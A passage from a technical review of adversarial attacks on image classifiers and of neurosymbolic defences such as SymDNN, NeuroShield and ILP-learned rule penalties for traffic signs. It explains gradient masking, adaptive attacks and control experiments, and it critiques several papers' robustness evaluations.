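The classifier answers "stop" if s is positive and "speed limit" otherwise. The input x is 0.52, the true label is "stop", and the budget is 0.04, so the attacker can move x anywhere from 0.48 to 0.56. At 0.52, x rounds to 0.5 and s is 0.5, so the answer is correct. Any x above 0.55 rounds to 0.6, which makes s −0.5 and the answer wrong, so the attacker can cause an error within the budget.

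PGD cannot find an adversarial input above 0.55 if it starts from x = 0.52. A slight change to x leaves the rounded value g(x) at 0.5, so the derivative is zero and PGD does not move, however many steps it takes. A random start would land above 0.55 one time in eight. But in an image with 3,072 rounded values, many of them may have to cross a threshold in the right direction at once, and a random start almost never achieves that.

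*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to get around this. The attacker runs the real classifier forwards, rounding included, but computes the gradient as if g were a smooth function with similar values. Rounding changes x only slightly, so the attacker can use x itself in place of g(x), which gives a derivative of 1. The derivative of s is then −10, so the attacker raises x. Two steps of 0.02 take x to 0.54 and then 0.56, where the real classifier errs. The rounding has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard step in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker on one defence and failed completely on another.

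Randomness can also mislead an attack, because the gradient from one random draw may point the wrong way. The randomised version of AutoAttack therefore averages the gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If a classifier repeats a computation many times, the gradient may become extremely small or large as it passes back through the repetitions. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by searching only among inputs that the repeated computation leaves unchanged.

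Gradient masking can occur in networks that have no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on voting data. The cause was the same numerical rounding that makes the gradient of cross-entropy zero when logits are very large. A modified DLR loss overcame the problem.

### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Adaptive attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0 and 9%, while the seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55%. Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, which did not mask gradients, kept 47%.

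The share of new defences with an adaptive test then rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, most of which added no robustness. Many of the original testers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

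*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Carlini and colleagues could get the code to run for only 46 of 211 defence papers that had made it public, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing documentation. This makes outside checks difficult, and a defence may remain unbroken because nobody else has managed to run it.

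Recent re-evaluations mostly repeat the pattern. Talluri summarises two from 2025. Kassis and colleagues found that diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean the input, collapses once the attacker computes its gradients correctly and samples its randomness properly. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same problem in the neighbouring field of training-data reconstruction, where adapting the attacks recovered substantially more private data.

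Some defences do withstand adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the compression, but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used substitute gradients. Models built to produce realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks.

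### Warning signs of a weak attack

Some results cannot occur if every attack works properly. Athalye and colleagues list the first five below, and the sixth follows from the definition of robust accuracy.

1. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so a worse result suggests that it is stuck or has a poor step size.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack did far better than the gradient-based FAB attack on the network by Xiao and colleagues.
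3. The success rate does not reach 100% at a huge budget. With no effective limit, the attacker could replace the image with a genuine image of another class.
4. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every perturbation within the smaller budget also lies within the larger one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* saw Auto-PGD's results move up and down as the budget grew.
5. Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
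6. Accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy. The attacker may leave the input unchanged, so the worst case cannot be better than the clean result. The tester has probably scored only the final perturbed images, or has used different test images for the two figures.

The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tests a malware classifier that stores its inputs with fewer bits, a form of rounding. Gradient-free and black-box attacks succeeded 18.7 to 31.5% of the time, compared with 31.2 to 37.2% for gradient-based ones, and the paper concludes that the robustness is genuine. Gradient-based attacks should succeed more often, as they did here, but the result would look the same if the black-box attacks had been weak.

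Automatic checks can miss gradient masking too. Talluri's tool, Auto-ART, flags a model when at least two of three signals appear: a large input gradient, a gradient that changes under noise, and a gap between white-box and black-box results. Talluri set the threshold for gradient size to reach the reported 92% detection rate on twelve known cases of masking. The tool would probably miss a rounding step, because its gradient is zero with or without noise and only the gap between attacks could appear. Talluri acknowledges that the gradient check is less informative for parts without useful derivatives, and hybrids have many such parts.

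### Attacking through rules, thresholds and rejection

Suppose a hybrid classifier labels an image "stop" if a network scores both "red" and "octagonal" above 0.5. For a stop sign with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, tiny changes to the scores don't affect the label, so the rule has a gradient of zero, although the network that produces the scores still has a nonzero gradient.

The product of the scores, here 0.63, is a natural smooth substitute for the attacker to lower, but it is a poor guide to the label. Scores of 0.6 and 0.6 have a product of 0.36 and the hybrid still answers "stop", while scores of 0.45 and 1.0 have a higher product, 0.45, and the rule fails. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect optimiser could lower it without causing an error. A better choice is the smaller score minus 0.5, which drops below zero exactly when the rule fails. Its gradient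 comes only from the attribute with the lower score, so the tester should also attack each attribute separately, in case the other one is easier to change.

Some hybrids derive a label through several chains of rules, called proofs, and keep only the k most probable. Gradients flow only through the proofs they keep. If k = 1 and "speed limit" has one proof with probability 0.30 and another with 0.28, the attacker receives no gradient for the second proof, even when a faint change to the image would raise its probability to 0.9. A tester can compute the gradient with all the proofs, or with a larger k, and then score the resulting attack with the original k. The network by Xiao and colleagues has a similar step inside its layers, designed to mask gradients, that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

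Other hybrids reject an input when the outputs break a rule. Suppose such a system classifies 450 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, rejects 350 and misclassifies 200. Its robust accuracy is 45% if a rejection counts as an error and 80% if it counts as a success. Under the second method, a system that rejects every image would score 100%. A paper should therefore give all three counts and the share of clean images that the system rejects at the same threshold.

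The attacker now has to cause an error without triggering the check. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests this for a defence of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The defence relies on a detector. In the adaptive attack, the attacker maximises the classification loss minus a penalty for alarming the detector, with a weight β on the penalty:

| Weight β | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6% |
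| 0.1 | 27.2% |
| 1 | 34.7% |

At β = 1, the attack gives so much weight to avoiding detection that it causes fewer errors. A tester who had tried only β = 0 and β = 1 would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 7.5 points. It is safer to try several weights and count an image as broken if the attack succeeds at any of them.

Tramèr and colleagues describe another way to evade a detector. The attacker takes a genuine image of another class and perturbs the input until its features inside the network match that image's. Against a hybrid, the same method could shift all the attributes together, so that they break no rule.

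In general, a test of a hybrid can proceed as follows:

1. Define the loss on the final label and compute it through the whole system, rules included.
2. Use smooth substitutes for hard steps when computing the gradient, but keep the real steps when computing the label.
3. If the system uses randomness, average the gradient over many draws.
4. Attack individual parts as well, because one weak part may be enough.
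5. Run gradient-free attacks on the real system with a generous number of queries.
6. Record errors and rejections separately, and check that every perturbed input is within the budget.

*ATAC* (2025), a paper on another defence of CLIP, illustrates the first three steps. The defence corrects an image only when a measured value passes a threshold. One of the paper's adaptive attacks uses this threshold and the size of the correction. It deliberately triggers the correction and maximises the loss through the whole pipeline, averaged over the defence's image transformations.

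Testing a defence's parts and testing the whole system are not substitutes for each other. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined several weak defences and found the combination barely harder to defeat than its parts. Gradient-free attacks are not a guaranteed check either. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows that the leading defence against score-based attacks fails under adaptive attacks. It then proposes a replacement that makes the reported loss jump, which also misleads random search. Such a defence could mislead a tester as well as an attacker, even if a white-box attack would succeed.

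Checking the budget matters because attackers can exceed it by mistake. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that their attack had cut accuracy to almost zero for a defence that views each image at several resolutions. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) argues that their code exceeded the 8/255 budget, with one example perturbed by about 83/255, and that the defence remains meaningfully robust within the budget.

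### SymDNN: a symbolic encoding in front of a network

*SymDNN* (Dey, Dasgupta and Chakrabarti, 2022) puts a symbolic step before the network. It cuts the training images into patches of 2 by 2 pixels and groups similar patches into 2,048 clusters, each with its own symbol. At test time, it replaces every patch with the average patch of the nearest cluster and passes the rebuilt image to an ordinary network. The symbols encode no rules about signs or shapes. The encoding is a form of rounding in several dimensions, so an attacker who computes its gradient gets zero almost everywhere.

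Dey and colleagues ran an adaptive test themselves, using BPDA. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack was 23% at a perturbation size of 8/255 and 42% at 4/255, which they present as their main white-box results. No independent re-test seems to have appeared. The table shows their results for three attacks, including DI-FGSM, which varies the image at random so that the perturbation transfers better to other models.

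| What the attacker knows | Budget | BPDA | AutoAttack | DI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and encoding | 8/255 | 23% | 21% | 40% |
| Network and encoding | 4/255 | 42% | 26% | 58% |
| Network only | 8/255 | 48% | 10% | 8% |
| Network only | 4/255 | 49% | 37% | 39% |
| Neither | 8/255 | 45% | 58% | 51% |
| Neither | 4/255 | 71% | 18% | 11% |

When the attacker knew both the network and the encoding, AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced accuracy to 26%, far below the 42% under BPDA. At 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack and DI-FGSM was lower when the attacker knew only the network (10% and 8%) than when the attacker also knew the encoding (21% and 40%). An attacker with full access could ignore the encoding and run the same attacks, so these figures would put white-box accuracy at 8% or less.

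The table also shows attackers who knew neither the network nor the encoding doing much worse with the larger budget under AutoAttack and DI-FGSM, although a larger budget should help them. The network without SymDNN shows the same reversal, with 8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 32% at 8/255, so the fault is probably in the test or its labels, not the encoding. A second table by Dey and colleagues, for an attacker who knows only the network, gives 49% under AutoAttack at 8/255 instead of 10%. If 49% is correct, the 8% limit may not hold either, and the lowest white-box result would be the 21% under AutoAttack.

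Dey and colleagues argue that SymDNN resists BPDA because its encoding took a large dataset and much computation to build and is therefore hard to approximate. This argument is weak because a white-box attacker already has the finished list of patches and does not need to rebuild it. The encoding also preserves images well enough that networks lose less than 0.4 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues showed that when a preprocessing step roughly preserves the image, the attacker can treat it as making no change when computing gradients. A distance-weighted average of nearby cluster patches would approximate the encoding more closely.

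A randomised version of SymDNN picks one of the 25 nearest symbols for each patch. Dey and colleagues consider expectation over transformation (EOT) impractical against it, but an attacker only needs to average over a moderate number of draws, and encoding an image takes about half a millisecond.

*Supplementary Material for SymDNN* reports tests that assume an attacker who does not know about the encoding. On ImageNet, accuracy was higher under PGD (68.75%) than under one-step FGSM (62.5%). This looks like the first warning sign, but it is weak evidence here because neither attack targeted the encoding. Several of the percentages are also exact sixteenths, so the test may have used as few as 16 images, in which case a single image would explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, the supplement reports 81% accuracy under AutoAttack in the L2 norm, but with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03) instead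 of the usual 0.5.

Dey and colleagues describe SymDNN as a first line of defence for small devices and say that it can't withstand every attack. They compare it with an adversarially trained model that takes up 705 megabytes, too large for such devices. It reached 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They don't test the same small network with adversarial training, a comparison that would show whether the encoding is a good use of limited memory.

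### Control experiments for the effect of rules

Suppose a hybrid has 52% robust accuracy under a strong attack, and its designers compare it with a published network at 44%. The 8-point gain could come from the rules, a larger backbone (the main network that processes the image), longer training or additional labels. The following table gives invented results for four control models tested on the same 10,000 images. Each model keeps the features of the one above it.

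| Control model | Robust accuracy | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone, data and training budget, with default adversarial training | 47% | The rules caused a gain that came from a larger network or longer training |
| Adversarial training carefully tuned | 49% | The rules beat adversarial training, when they beat only a poor version of it |
| Attribute labels added, but no rules | 51% | The rules caused a gain that came from the extra labels |
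| Scrambled rules added | 51.5% | The content of the rules matters, when any similar constraint would do |

In this case the model with the correct rules scores half a point higher than the one with scrambled rules, which is about one standard error of either score. The designers would need several training runs of each model before claiming any effect.

The tuned baseline is important because Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the new component blocks the attack used in training, the network rarely trains on successful perturbations and never learns to resist them. A paper that compares such a combination only with an undefended network would still report a large gain. The tester should also tune an attack to the baseline and give it as many steps and restarts as the attack on the hybrid.

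In the control with attribute labels, the network learns to predict "red" and "octagonal" as an additional task, while an ordinary learned layer produces the class. People had to supply these labels, which contain more information about each image than the class name does. If a hybrid beats only networks trained on class names, its advantage may come from the richer labels rather than the rules.

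The right way to scramble the rules depends on the hybrid. If the rules are in the training loss, as in NeuroShield, the tester can reassign them at random while keeping their number and form the same, for instance by penalising "stop" unless the sign is blue and triangular. If the rules compute the label from attributes, scrambling them after training would only ruin clean accuracy. The tester can instead give each class an arbitrary code, such as 1-0-1-1, and train the network to predict its digits. If this model is as robust as the original hybrid, the benefit comes from spreading the decision over several outputs, not from the meaning of the attributes. Any such benefit needs its own adaptive test, since one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented used error-correcting codes in place of ordinary class outputs.

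Designers can also test their explanation of why a defence works directly, by strengthening the claimed mechanism. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* did this for BiDO, a privacy defence meant to protect training images by reducing the statistical dependence between them and the network's internal values. The published version did not reduce this dependence. When the researchers changed a setting so that it did, the measured dependence in an early layer fell from 73.7 to 2.2. The attack's success rate still rose from 78.0% to 81.5%, so BiDO's protection had some other cause.

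For a hybrid with rules in its loss, the equivalent test is to raise the weight of the rules step by step and measure rule violations and robust accuracy on attacked images. If violations fall and robust accuracy does not rise, obeying the rules does not make the classifier more robust. If robust accuracy rises while violations stay the same, the gain comes from something other than obeying the rules.

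## Putting rules into the training loss

A rule in the training loss acts only by changing the network's weights, as adversarial training does. Adversarial training already makes networks much more robust, so a rule-based loss has to improve on it.

### The baseline: adversarial training

In adversarial training, the network learns from images perturbed to raise its own loss. Mądry and colleagues stated the aim as a min-max problem:

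min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and E for the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst perturbation within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training, applied to those worst cases. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
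2. Run a few steps of PGD on each image against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and its gradient with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as fixed.
4. Update the weights, discard the perturbations and continue with the next batch.

New perturbations are needed for each weight update because the last update may have made the old ones harmless. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so using seven steps makes training take roughly eight times as long. FGSM needs only one step, but a network trained on it may learn to mask its gradients and then fail against PGD. FreeAT saves computation by using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, but networks trained with it were less robust than PGD-trained ones in the earlier comparison.

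Current versions change the loss, the data or both. TRADES adds a separate term for stability:

L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises answers that change under perturbation. A larger β usually makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. The leading networks also train for longer on far more images, most of them synthetic.

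### How a rule becomes a penalty

"A stop sign is octagonal" is either true or false of a prediction, but training needs a number that changes smoothly with the network's outputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derive such a number from the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule. They treat each output pᵢ as the probability that one statement is true, independently of the others:

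semantic loss = −ln Σ ∏ pᵢ ∏ (1 − pⱼ)

The sum covers every combination of true and false statements that satisfies the rule. Within each combination, the first product covers the true statements and the second the false ones.

Suppose a network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and "octagonal" a probability of 0.2. The only combination that breaks the rule is "stop, but not octagonal", which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The other combinations have a total probability of 0.28, so the penalty is −ln 0.28, or about 1.27. The designer multiplies this penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the classification loss.

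A soft implication compares the two confidences directly. The rule "A implies B" has a degree of truth of p_B / p_A if p_A is larger than p_B, and 1 otherwise. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that value, here −ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.50. The table shows both penalties for other outputs.

| "Stop" | "Octagonal" | Semantic loss | Soft implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.27 | 1.50 |
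| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 |

Training can reduce either penalty by raising "octagonal" or by lowering "stop". In the first row, the soft implication penalty is more sensitive to "octagonal" (derivative −5) than to "stop" (derivative 1.1).

Neither penalty depends on the true label. If the network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign with confidence 0.9 and as round with confidence 0.95, the prediction is wrong but satisfies the rule that speed limit signs are round. Only the classification loss corrects this error.

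Rules help most when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with the rule that every image belongs to exactly one class. With 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, the rule raised accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%. With all the labels, accuracy was 99.34% without the rule and 99.36% with it. These figures are for unattacked images, and they leave open whether a rule improves robustness when all the data are labelled. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) point out in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* that fully labelled data already contain the relationships between classes. A rule adds no new facts to such data, but it can still change which features the network learns.

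### NeuroShield: design

*NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) combines rule penalties with adversarial training. It uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes of sign. A fixed table lists each class's attributes, including shape, colours, icon and category.

Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues use a ResNet-18, a common small image network, as the backbone. They shrink its first filter from 7-by-7 to 3-by-3 and remove an early pooling layer, which preserves more detail in small images. The backbone turns each image into 512 numbers. One output layer, or head, predicts the class from these numbers, and a separate small two-layer head predicts each attribute, such as shape, which has five possible values. They train the network from scratch for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, on both clean images and images perturbed by FGSM or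 PGD within 8/255.

At first, a separate soft implication for each attribute had little effect on robustness. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues therefore introduced a joint rule loss, which checks all the attributes of a class together:

joint loss = −ln min(∏ pⱼ^wⱼ / p_class, 1)

Here pⱼ is the probability of the attribute value the rule requires, and wⱼ is the weight of that attribute. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. After each epoch, the attributes the network predicts worst receive larger weights.

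Suppose the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, "red" 0.8, "octagonal" 0.5 and the correct icon 0.9, with all weights equal to 1. The probabilities of the three attributes (red, octagonal and the icon) multiply to 0.36, so the joint loss is −ln(0.36/0.9), or about 0.92.

While the ratio stays below 1, the loss splits into two parts:

joint loss = Σ wⱼ · (−ln pⱼ) + ln p_class

If the network predicts the right class, the first part is the weighted cross-entropy for predicting the sign's attributes. The second part slightly lowers the class confidence. Since the published total loss has no separate term for attribute labels, the joint loss also has to train the attribute heads. Much of what the paper calls rule supervision is therefore ordinary attribute prediction.

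The total loss also includes what Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues call a semantic loss, a simplified variant of the one by Xu and colleagues. It spreads the target probability equally over all classes with the same listed attributes, such as the speed limit signs, and penalises the network for departing from this target. If two classes have the same attributes, the target is 0.5 for each. A network that gives the correct class 0.98 and the other 0.01 then has a penalty of about 1.6, although it breaks no rule. The semantic loss resembles label smoothing, a standard training method that lowers the target for the correct class and needs no rules. For a class with a unique set of attributes, this loss is the same as cross-entropy.

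### NeuroShield: results and explanation

The table shows accuracy in percent for all eight training methods. The attacks use a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 98.67 | 36.7 | 25.5 |
| FGSM images only | 96.5 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| PGD images only | 4.5 | 43.6 | 38.65 |
| FGSM and clean images | 96.40 | 46.70 | 34.10 |
| PGD and clean images | 7.00 | 44.3 | 39.70 |
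| Rules, no adversarial training | 97.90 | 38.30 | 19.90 |
| Rules, FGSM and clean images | 98.20 | 63.10 | 42.68 |
| Rules, PGD and clean images | 98.5 | 65.75 | 56.00 |

Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues report that accuracy under PGD is 17.35 points higher in the last row than with training on PGD images only. Rules without adversarial training, however, lowered accuracy under PGD by 5.6 points and raised it under FGSM by only 1.6. The researchers conclude that rules are not enough on their own but complement adversarial training.

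Their explanation is that standard adversarial training requires only the class to stay correct under attack, which the network can achieve with fragile features that have little to do with what a person would call the sign's shape or colour. The joint loss adds a penalty when an attack changes an attribute but not the class. In the example above, if a perturbation leaves "stop" at 0.9 but lowers "octagonal" from 0.5 to 0.1, the classification loss stays at 0.11, while the joint loss rises from 0.92 to 2.53. All the heads use the same 512 numbers, so reducing this penalty also changes the features used to predict the class.

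Rules alone may have done so little because, without adversarial training, the network learns to satisfy them only on clean images, where the class and attributes are usually easy to predict together. The paper doesn't measure how often predictions on attacked images break the rules with and without the joint loss, which would test this explanation directly. It offers a two-dimensional plot in which attacked images lie closer to clean ones for the hybrid than for an ordinary ResNet. Such plots can distort distances, and this one can't separate the effect of the rules from that of adversarial training.

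### Is the gain real?

The network trained only on PGD images classifies 4.5% of clean images correctly and 38.65% of attacked ones. Random guessing among 43 classes would give 2.3%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the 38.65% must measure something other than robust accuracy. The network trained on both PGD and clean images has the same problem, with 7.00% on clean images and 39.70% on attacked ones.

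Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues suggest that strong perturbations distorted the representation of clean data. That is hard to accept for a network that also trained on clean images. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy by far less than this. Their explanation would also require the rule losses to raise clean accuracy from 7.00% to 98.5%. A fault in the training or evaluation of the two PGD baselines is more likely. A working baseline might score well above 39.70% under PGD, so the gain of 17.35 points is not established.

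The FGSM-trained networks have normal clean accuracy and are a more credible comparison. The hybrid trains on both FGSM and clean images, so its closest baseline is the network that does the same. Adding the rule losses and attribute heads raised accuracy from 46.70% to 63.10% under FGSM, but only from 34.10% to 42.68% under PGD. The 8.6-point gain under PGD, the stronger attack, is the better estimate of the improvement in robustness, but it still may not come from the rules.

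The paper has no control that trains attribute heads on ordinary attribute labels without the rule loss. It is also unclear whether the baselines have the same modified first layers as the hybrid. A control for the softened class targets would be useful too, since they could affect robustness without any logical rule.

The attack may also have been weak. The paper doesn't give the number of PGD steps or the step size, and it reports no AutoAttack results. The undefended network kept 25.5% accuracy under PGD, whereas undefended networks on CIFAR-10 fall to zero under AutoAttack at the same budget. This difference doesn't prove that the attack was weak, because traffic signs may be easier to classify robustly than CIFAR-10 photographs, but it does mean that a stronger test is needed.

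A further experiment used a budget of 0.5, on the scale from 0 to 1, to compare NeuroShield with a transformer called LNL-MoEx. The FGSM-trained hybrid reached 74% accuracy under FGSM and 25% under PGD. A budget of 0.5 is large enough to turn every image grey, so if the test also used this budget, a successful attack would have reduced the classifier to little more than guessing. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that PGD training at 0.5 failed to converge.

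The larger version of LNL-MoEx scored 77.8% under FGSM and 59.4% under PGD, while NeuroShield's best results at 8/255 were 65.75% and 56.00%. NeuroShield narrowly beat the smaller version under PGD, 56.0% to 55.4%, with a smaller network and 10 training epochs instead of 100. The perturbation budgets may differ, however, because Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues took the transformer results from an earlier paper that tested budgets as large as 1.

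### Rules learned by inductive logic programming

NeuroShield's designers wrote its rules by hand. *Trustworthy Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, University of Surrey, 2024) instead uses inductive logic programming (ILP) to learn rules. ILP searches for logical rules that cover positive examples and exclude negative ones.

Their system, Aleph, receives facts such as "sign A is a red circle" and "sign B is a black circle", with A labeled as a no-passing sign and B as something else. It picks a positive example, builds the most specific rule that describes it, and simplifies that rule. It then removes the positive examples the rule covers and repeats until none remain. Here it could learn that a no-passing sign is red and circular, since "circular" alone would wrongly include B.

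Aleph learned one rule for each of 11 classes, using five shapes and four colours. A convolutional network then learned to predict class, shape and colour, with a loss that combined a cross-entropy term for each prediction with a rule penalty. To compute the penalty, Chaghazardi and colleagues take the three probabilities that each rule requires and either multiply them (the product version) or use the smallest (the Gödel version). If the network gives "no passing" 0.8, "circle" 0.7 and "red" 0.9, the rule is satisfied to degree 0.504 in the product version and 0.7 in the Gödel version. If no other rule scores higher, the penalties are about 0.5 and 0.3.

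The penalty uses the rule that best fits the prediction, which may not be the rule for the true class, so it rewards confident, consistent answers even when they are wrong. Greater confidence alone might explain part of a benefit. A control that rewards confidence without rules would test this, and Xu and colleagues included one in their MNIST study. With 100 labels, the control reached 96.27% accuracy, compared with 98.38% for the semantic loss, so most of the gain there did not require the rule.

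Chaghazardi and colleagues trained on 150 GTSRB images per class, 1,650 in total, for 20 epochs, and averaged the results of ten training runs. They tested on 50 ordinary images per class and on existing collections of attacked signs:

- "Subtle" and "LoveHate", made with RP2, an attack designed to work on physical signs;
- "Dirty", from research on physical attacks on traffic signs;
- "Dart", from a paper on deceiving autonomous cars with altered signs;
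- "Shadow", which uses shadows as the perturbation.

On stop signs, the Gödel version was slightly more accurate than the baseline on ordinary images and clearly more accurate on all five attacked sets. The product version also beat the baseline on every attacked set, but by less than the Gödel version. On "Dart", both versions improved accuracy for most of the other signs. The study presents accuracies only in bar charts without values, so the size of the gains cannot be compared with NeuroShield's.

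The baseline appears to be the same network, trained to predict class, shape and colour but without the rule penalty, so the extra labels alone cannot explain the gain. In this respect it is a better control than NeuroShield's baseline. The Gödel and product versions use identical rules but perform differently, so the mathematical form of a penalty also affects the result. A test with scrambled rules could show how much the rules' content contributes.

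The evidence on attacks is weaker because the altered images came from earlier work and were not optimised against the tested networks. The study also reports no PGD or AutoAttack results under a fixed perturbation budget and includes no adversarial training. The results suggest that rule penalties can help against some existing physical-style attacks on a small dataset, but they are not evidence of white-box robustness.

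### Predicting attributes without rules

Several studies have tested whether extra prediction tasks improve robustness on their own. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) first consider an attacker who must disrupt all the tasks at once. The input gradients of different tasks point in different directions and partly cancel when added. If M tasks have unrelated gradients of equal average size, the combined gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so four such tasks would halve it.

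Correlated tasks bring less benefit. If every pair of gradients has correlation ρ, the formula by Mao and colleagues becomes √((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M). With four tasks and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.79, a reduction of only 21%. A traffic sign's class determines its shape and colour, so the gradients for these tasks may be strongly correlated. The theory also doesn't cover an attacker who needs to change only the class, not the attributes.

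Mao and colleagues therefore also tested attacks on a single task. They trained ResNet-18 models on 110 pairs of main and auxiliary tasks from Taskonomy, a collection of indoor images. The tasks included depth estimation, edge detection and labelling each pixel by object type. Under 50-step PGD at 4/255, adding the auxiliary task improved the main task's result in 90 of the pairs. The average improvement across all 110 was 10.23%. Auxiliary tasks also helped when combined with adversarial training. On street scenes, they raised the overlap between predicted and true object areas by 2.4 points under attack and reduced the depth error by 8.4%.

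A replication by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, was much less favourable. They used the same 11 Taskonomy tasks but also varied the norm, budget and network. They confirmed the benefit for L2 attacks but found no reliable benefit for L∞ attacks at 8/255 or for budgets above 4/255. With the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 backbones, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than single-task models when the attacker targeted one task. Mao and colleagues used a smaller budget, 4/255, for attacks on a single task, which may explain part of the disagreement about those attacks. Budget cannot explain the whole disagreement, because they also attacked several tasks at once with L∞ budgets of up to 16/255 and still found multi-task models more robust.

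Ghamizi and colleagues also tried giving vulnerable tasks less weight in the loss. This greatly improved results under PGD, but the gain disappeared under Auto-PGD and under an adaptive attack that adjusts the weight of each task at every step. Choosing auxiliary tasks that were hard to attack did improve robustness, so the choice of tasks matters more than their number. NeuroShield also adjusts the weights of its attributes during training, but its paper reports no results under Auto-PGD or an adaptive attack.

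Later work combined auxiliary tasks with adversarial training from the start. *GAT* (2023), which uses no logical rules, reports 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, higher than eight other adversarial training methods. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, GAT raised robust AUC from 50% to 83%. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and 50% is no better than chance.

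These studies show that an auxiliary task can improve or reduce robustness, even without rules. They don't show how much attribute heads alone would have helped NeuroShield, because most of their tasks are unlike predicting the named attributes of a traffic sign.

### What remains after training

A training loss can enforce a rule only on the images used in training. Melacci and colleagues note that this gives no guarantee elsewhere in the input space, and that the network may still break the rule even on the training images, because the penalty is only one part of the loss. Adversarial training extends enforcement to perturbed training images, but only to those that the training attack finds. At test time, the rule affects the class only through the learned weights. NeuroShield keeps its attribute heads, but its paper describes no step that corrects or rejects a class when the attributes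 contradict it, so an image labelled both "stop" and "round" still counts as a stop sign.

Melacci and colleagues therefore use their rules twice, as a penalty in training and as a check on each new image. For the rule that every cat is an animal, an output of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.3 for "animal" has a violation of 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. They add the weighted violations of all the rules and reject the image if the total exceeds a threshold. In their experiments, this check rejects about 10% of clean validation images. An attacker who knows the rules can still bypass it by making the wrong labels consistent with the rules, but needs a larger perturbation.

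A network without such a check is at least easy to test. It doesn't use the rules or their thresholds to make predictions, so an attacker can compute its gradients in the usual way, and AutoAttack can run without smooth substitutes for hard logical steps. The same attack can run on the hybrid, a network with only attribute heads, and an adversarially trained baseline.

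## Deriving the label by rules from predicted attributes

A rule that computes the label from predicted attributes is still used after training. It determines how many of those attributes an attacker has to change to get a different class.

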